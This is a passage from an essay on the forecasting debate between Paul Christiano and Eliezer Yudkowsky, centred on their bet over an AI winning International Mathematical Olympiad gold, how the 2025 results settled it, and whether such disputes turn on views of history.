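In a later conversation, which MIRI dates to October and November 2021, Yudkowsky offered what he thought was a counterexample. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play, perhaps a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. Christiano replied that few people had been working on that problem, and that his view was about crowded fields with a lot of money in them. Like "not yet", this reply could have become a way to excuse every awkward result. But he also said that his view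 would be seriously challenged if a clever idea in an uncrowded field led to a big commercial application.

### The Olympiad bet

They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold standard in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

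The likelihood ratio for a gold was 0.16/0.08, or 2, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano called this one bit of credit. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. One reader thought a factor of 2 was far too much because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, so it was a poor test of their overall views of AI.

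He also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, from 30% to perhaps 50%. This implies that he thought a gold was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it wasn't. By the same arithmetic, no gold by 2025 should have lowered his probability only slightly, to about 28%.

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard by solving four Math Olympiad problems. Experts first translated the questions into a formal language, and the computers ran for two to three days. Christiano had said that a silver would not change his views. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a DeepMind model solved five of the six problems in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points. It worked in ordinary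 language and within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours. Olympiad officials graded its answers but did not examine the system. OpenAI's model got the same score, although TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that DeepMind complained that OpenAI's grading was unofficial.

Yudkowsky had won, and a reader of the original post reported that Christiano accepted this. But even this bet had loose terms. Christiano wrote in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that people were confusing two deadlines, the start of the 2025 contest and the end of that year. Both men had used the end of the year at some point.

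The result did little to settle their original argument. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold unlikely, and he won because he had given it a higher probability than Christiano had. Some bettors on the market had put it above 50% in early 2022. Both AI models also failed problem 6, as did 569 of the 630 students, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Christiano had said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his views somewhat less. A silver followed a year later by a gold seems to fit the gradual progress he expected at least as well as the sudden jumps Yudkowsky expected.

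Christiano had foreseen most of this. He wrote in 2022 that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving wasn't a crowded field, and little about extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend. He and his opponent chose the Olympiad because they disagreed about it, and they couldn't find a disagreement on questions closer to their argument. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of what the two had been arguing about.

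### Whether these are disputes about history

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think that more technical knowledge won't end arguments like this. They studied the debate over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society, and concluded that the two sides differ mainly in their philosophy of history and technological change. They argue that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technology will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate. They think none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

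Christiano believed that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so they had little technical disagreement about the Olympiad. They disagreed about whether the Wright brothers or a steadily improving industry was the better guide to AI. The earlier dispute over the outside view was similar.

But technical facts did change the forecasts. Christiano first put the chance of a gold below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. A former Olympiad medallist argued that the chance of a gold and the chance of solving the hardest problem should be much further apart, because programs could already handle many of the geometry questions. The engineer's dispute with Shapira over reliability is also largely technical, because people can measure the reliability of AI systems as they build them.

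Views of history are also more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini suggest. People can check why Intel's customers bought microprocessors or how fast ships grew, even though nobody can prove what technology will do over the next thousand years. Shapira's account of why programmable chips won is a claim about causes, and the recollections of the 4004's designers are partly evidence against it. A view of history can also produce a prediction with a date. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams wrongly predicted from the growth of coal production that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

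Fisher and Severini also point out that believing general AI is inevitable could make it come true, because people who believe this have a strong reason to race to build it first. No likelihood ratio will fix this problem. If companies converge on goal-complete AI because their founders and investors expected it, Shapira will have predicted the outcome correctly, but that won't show he was right about the cause.
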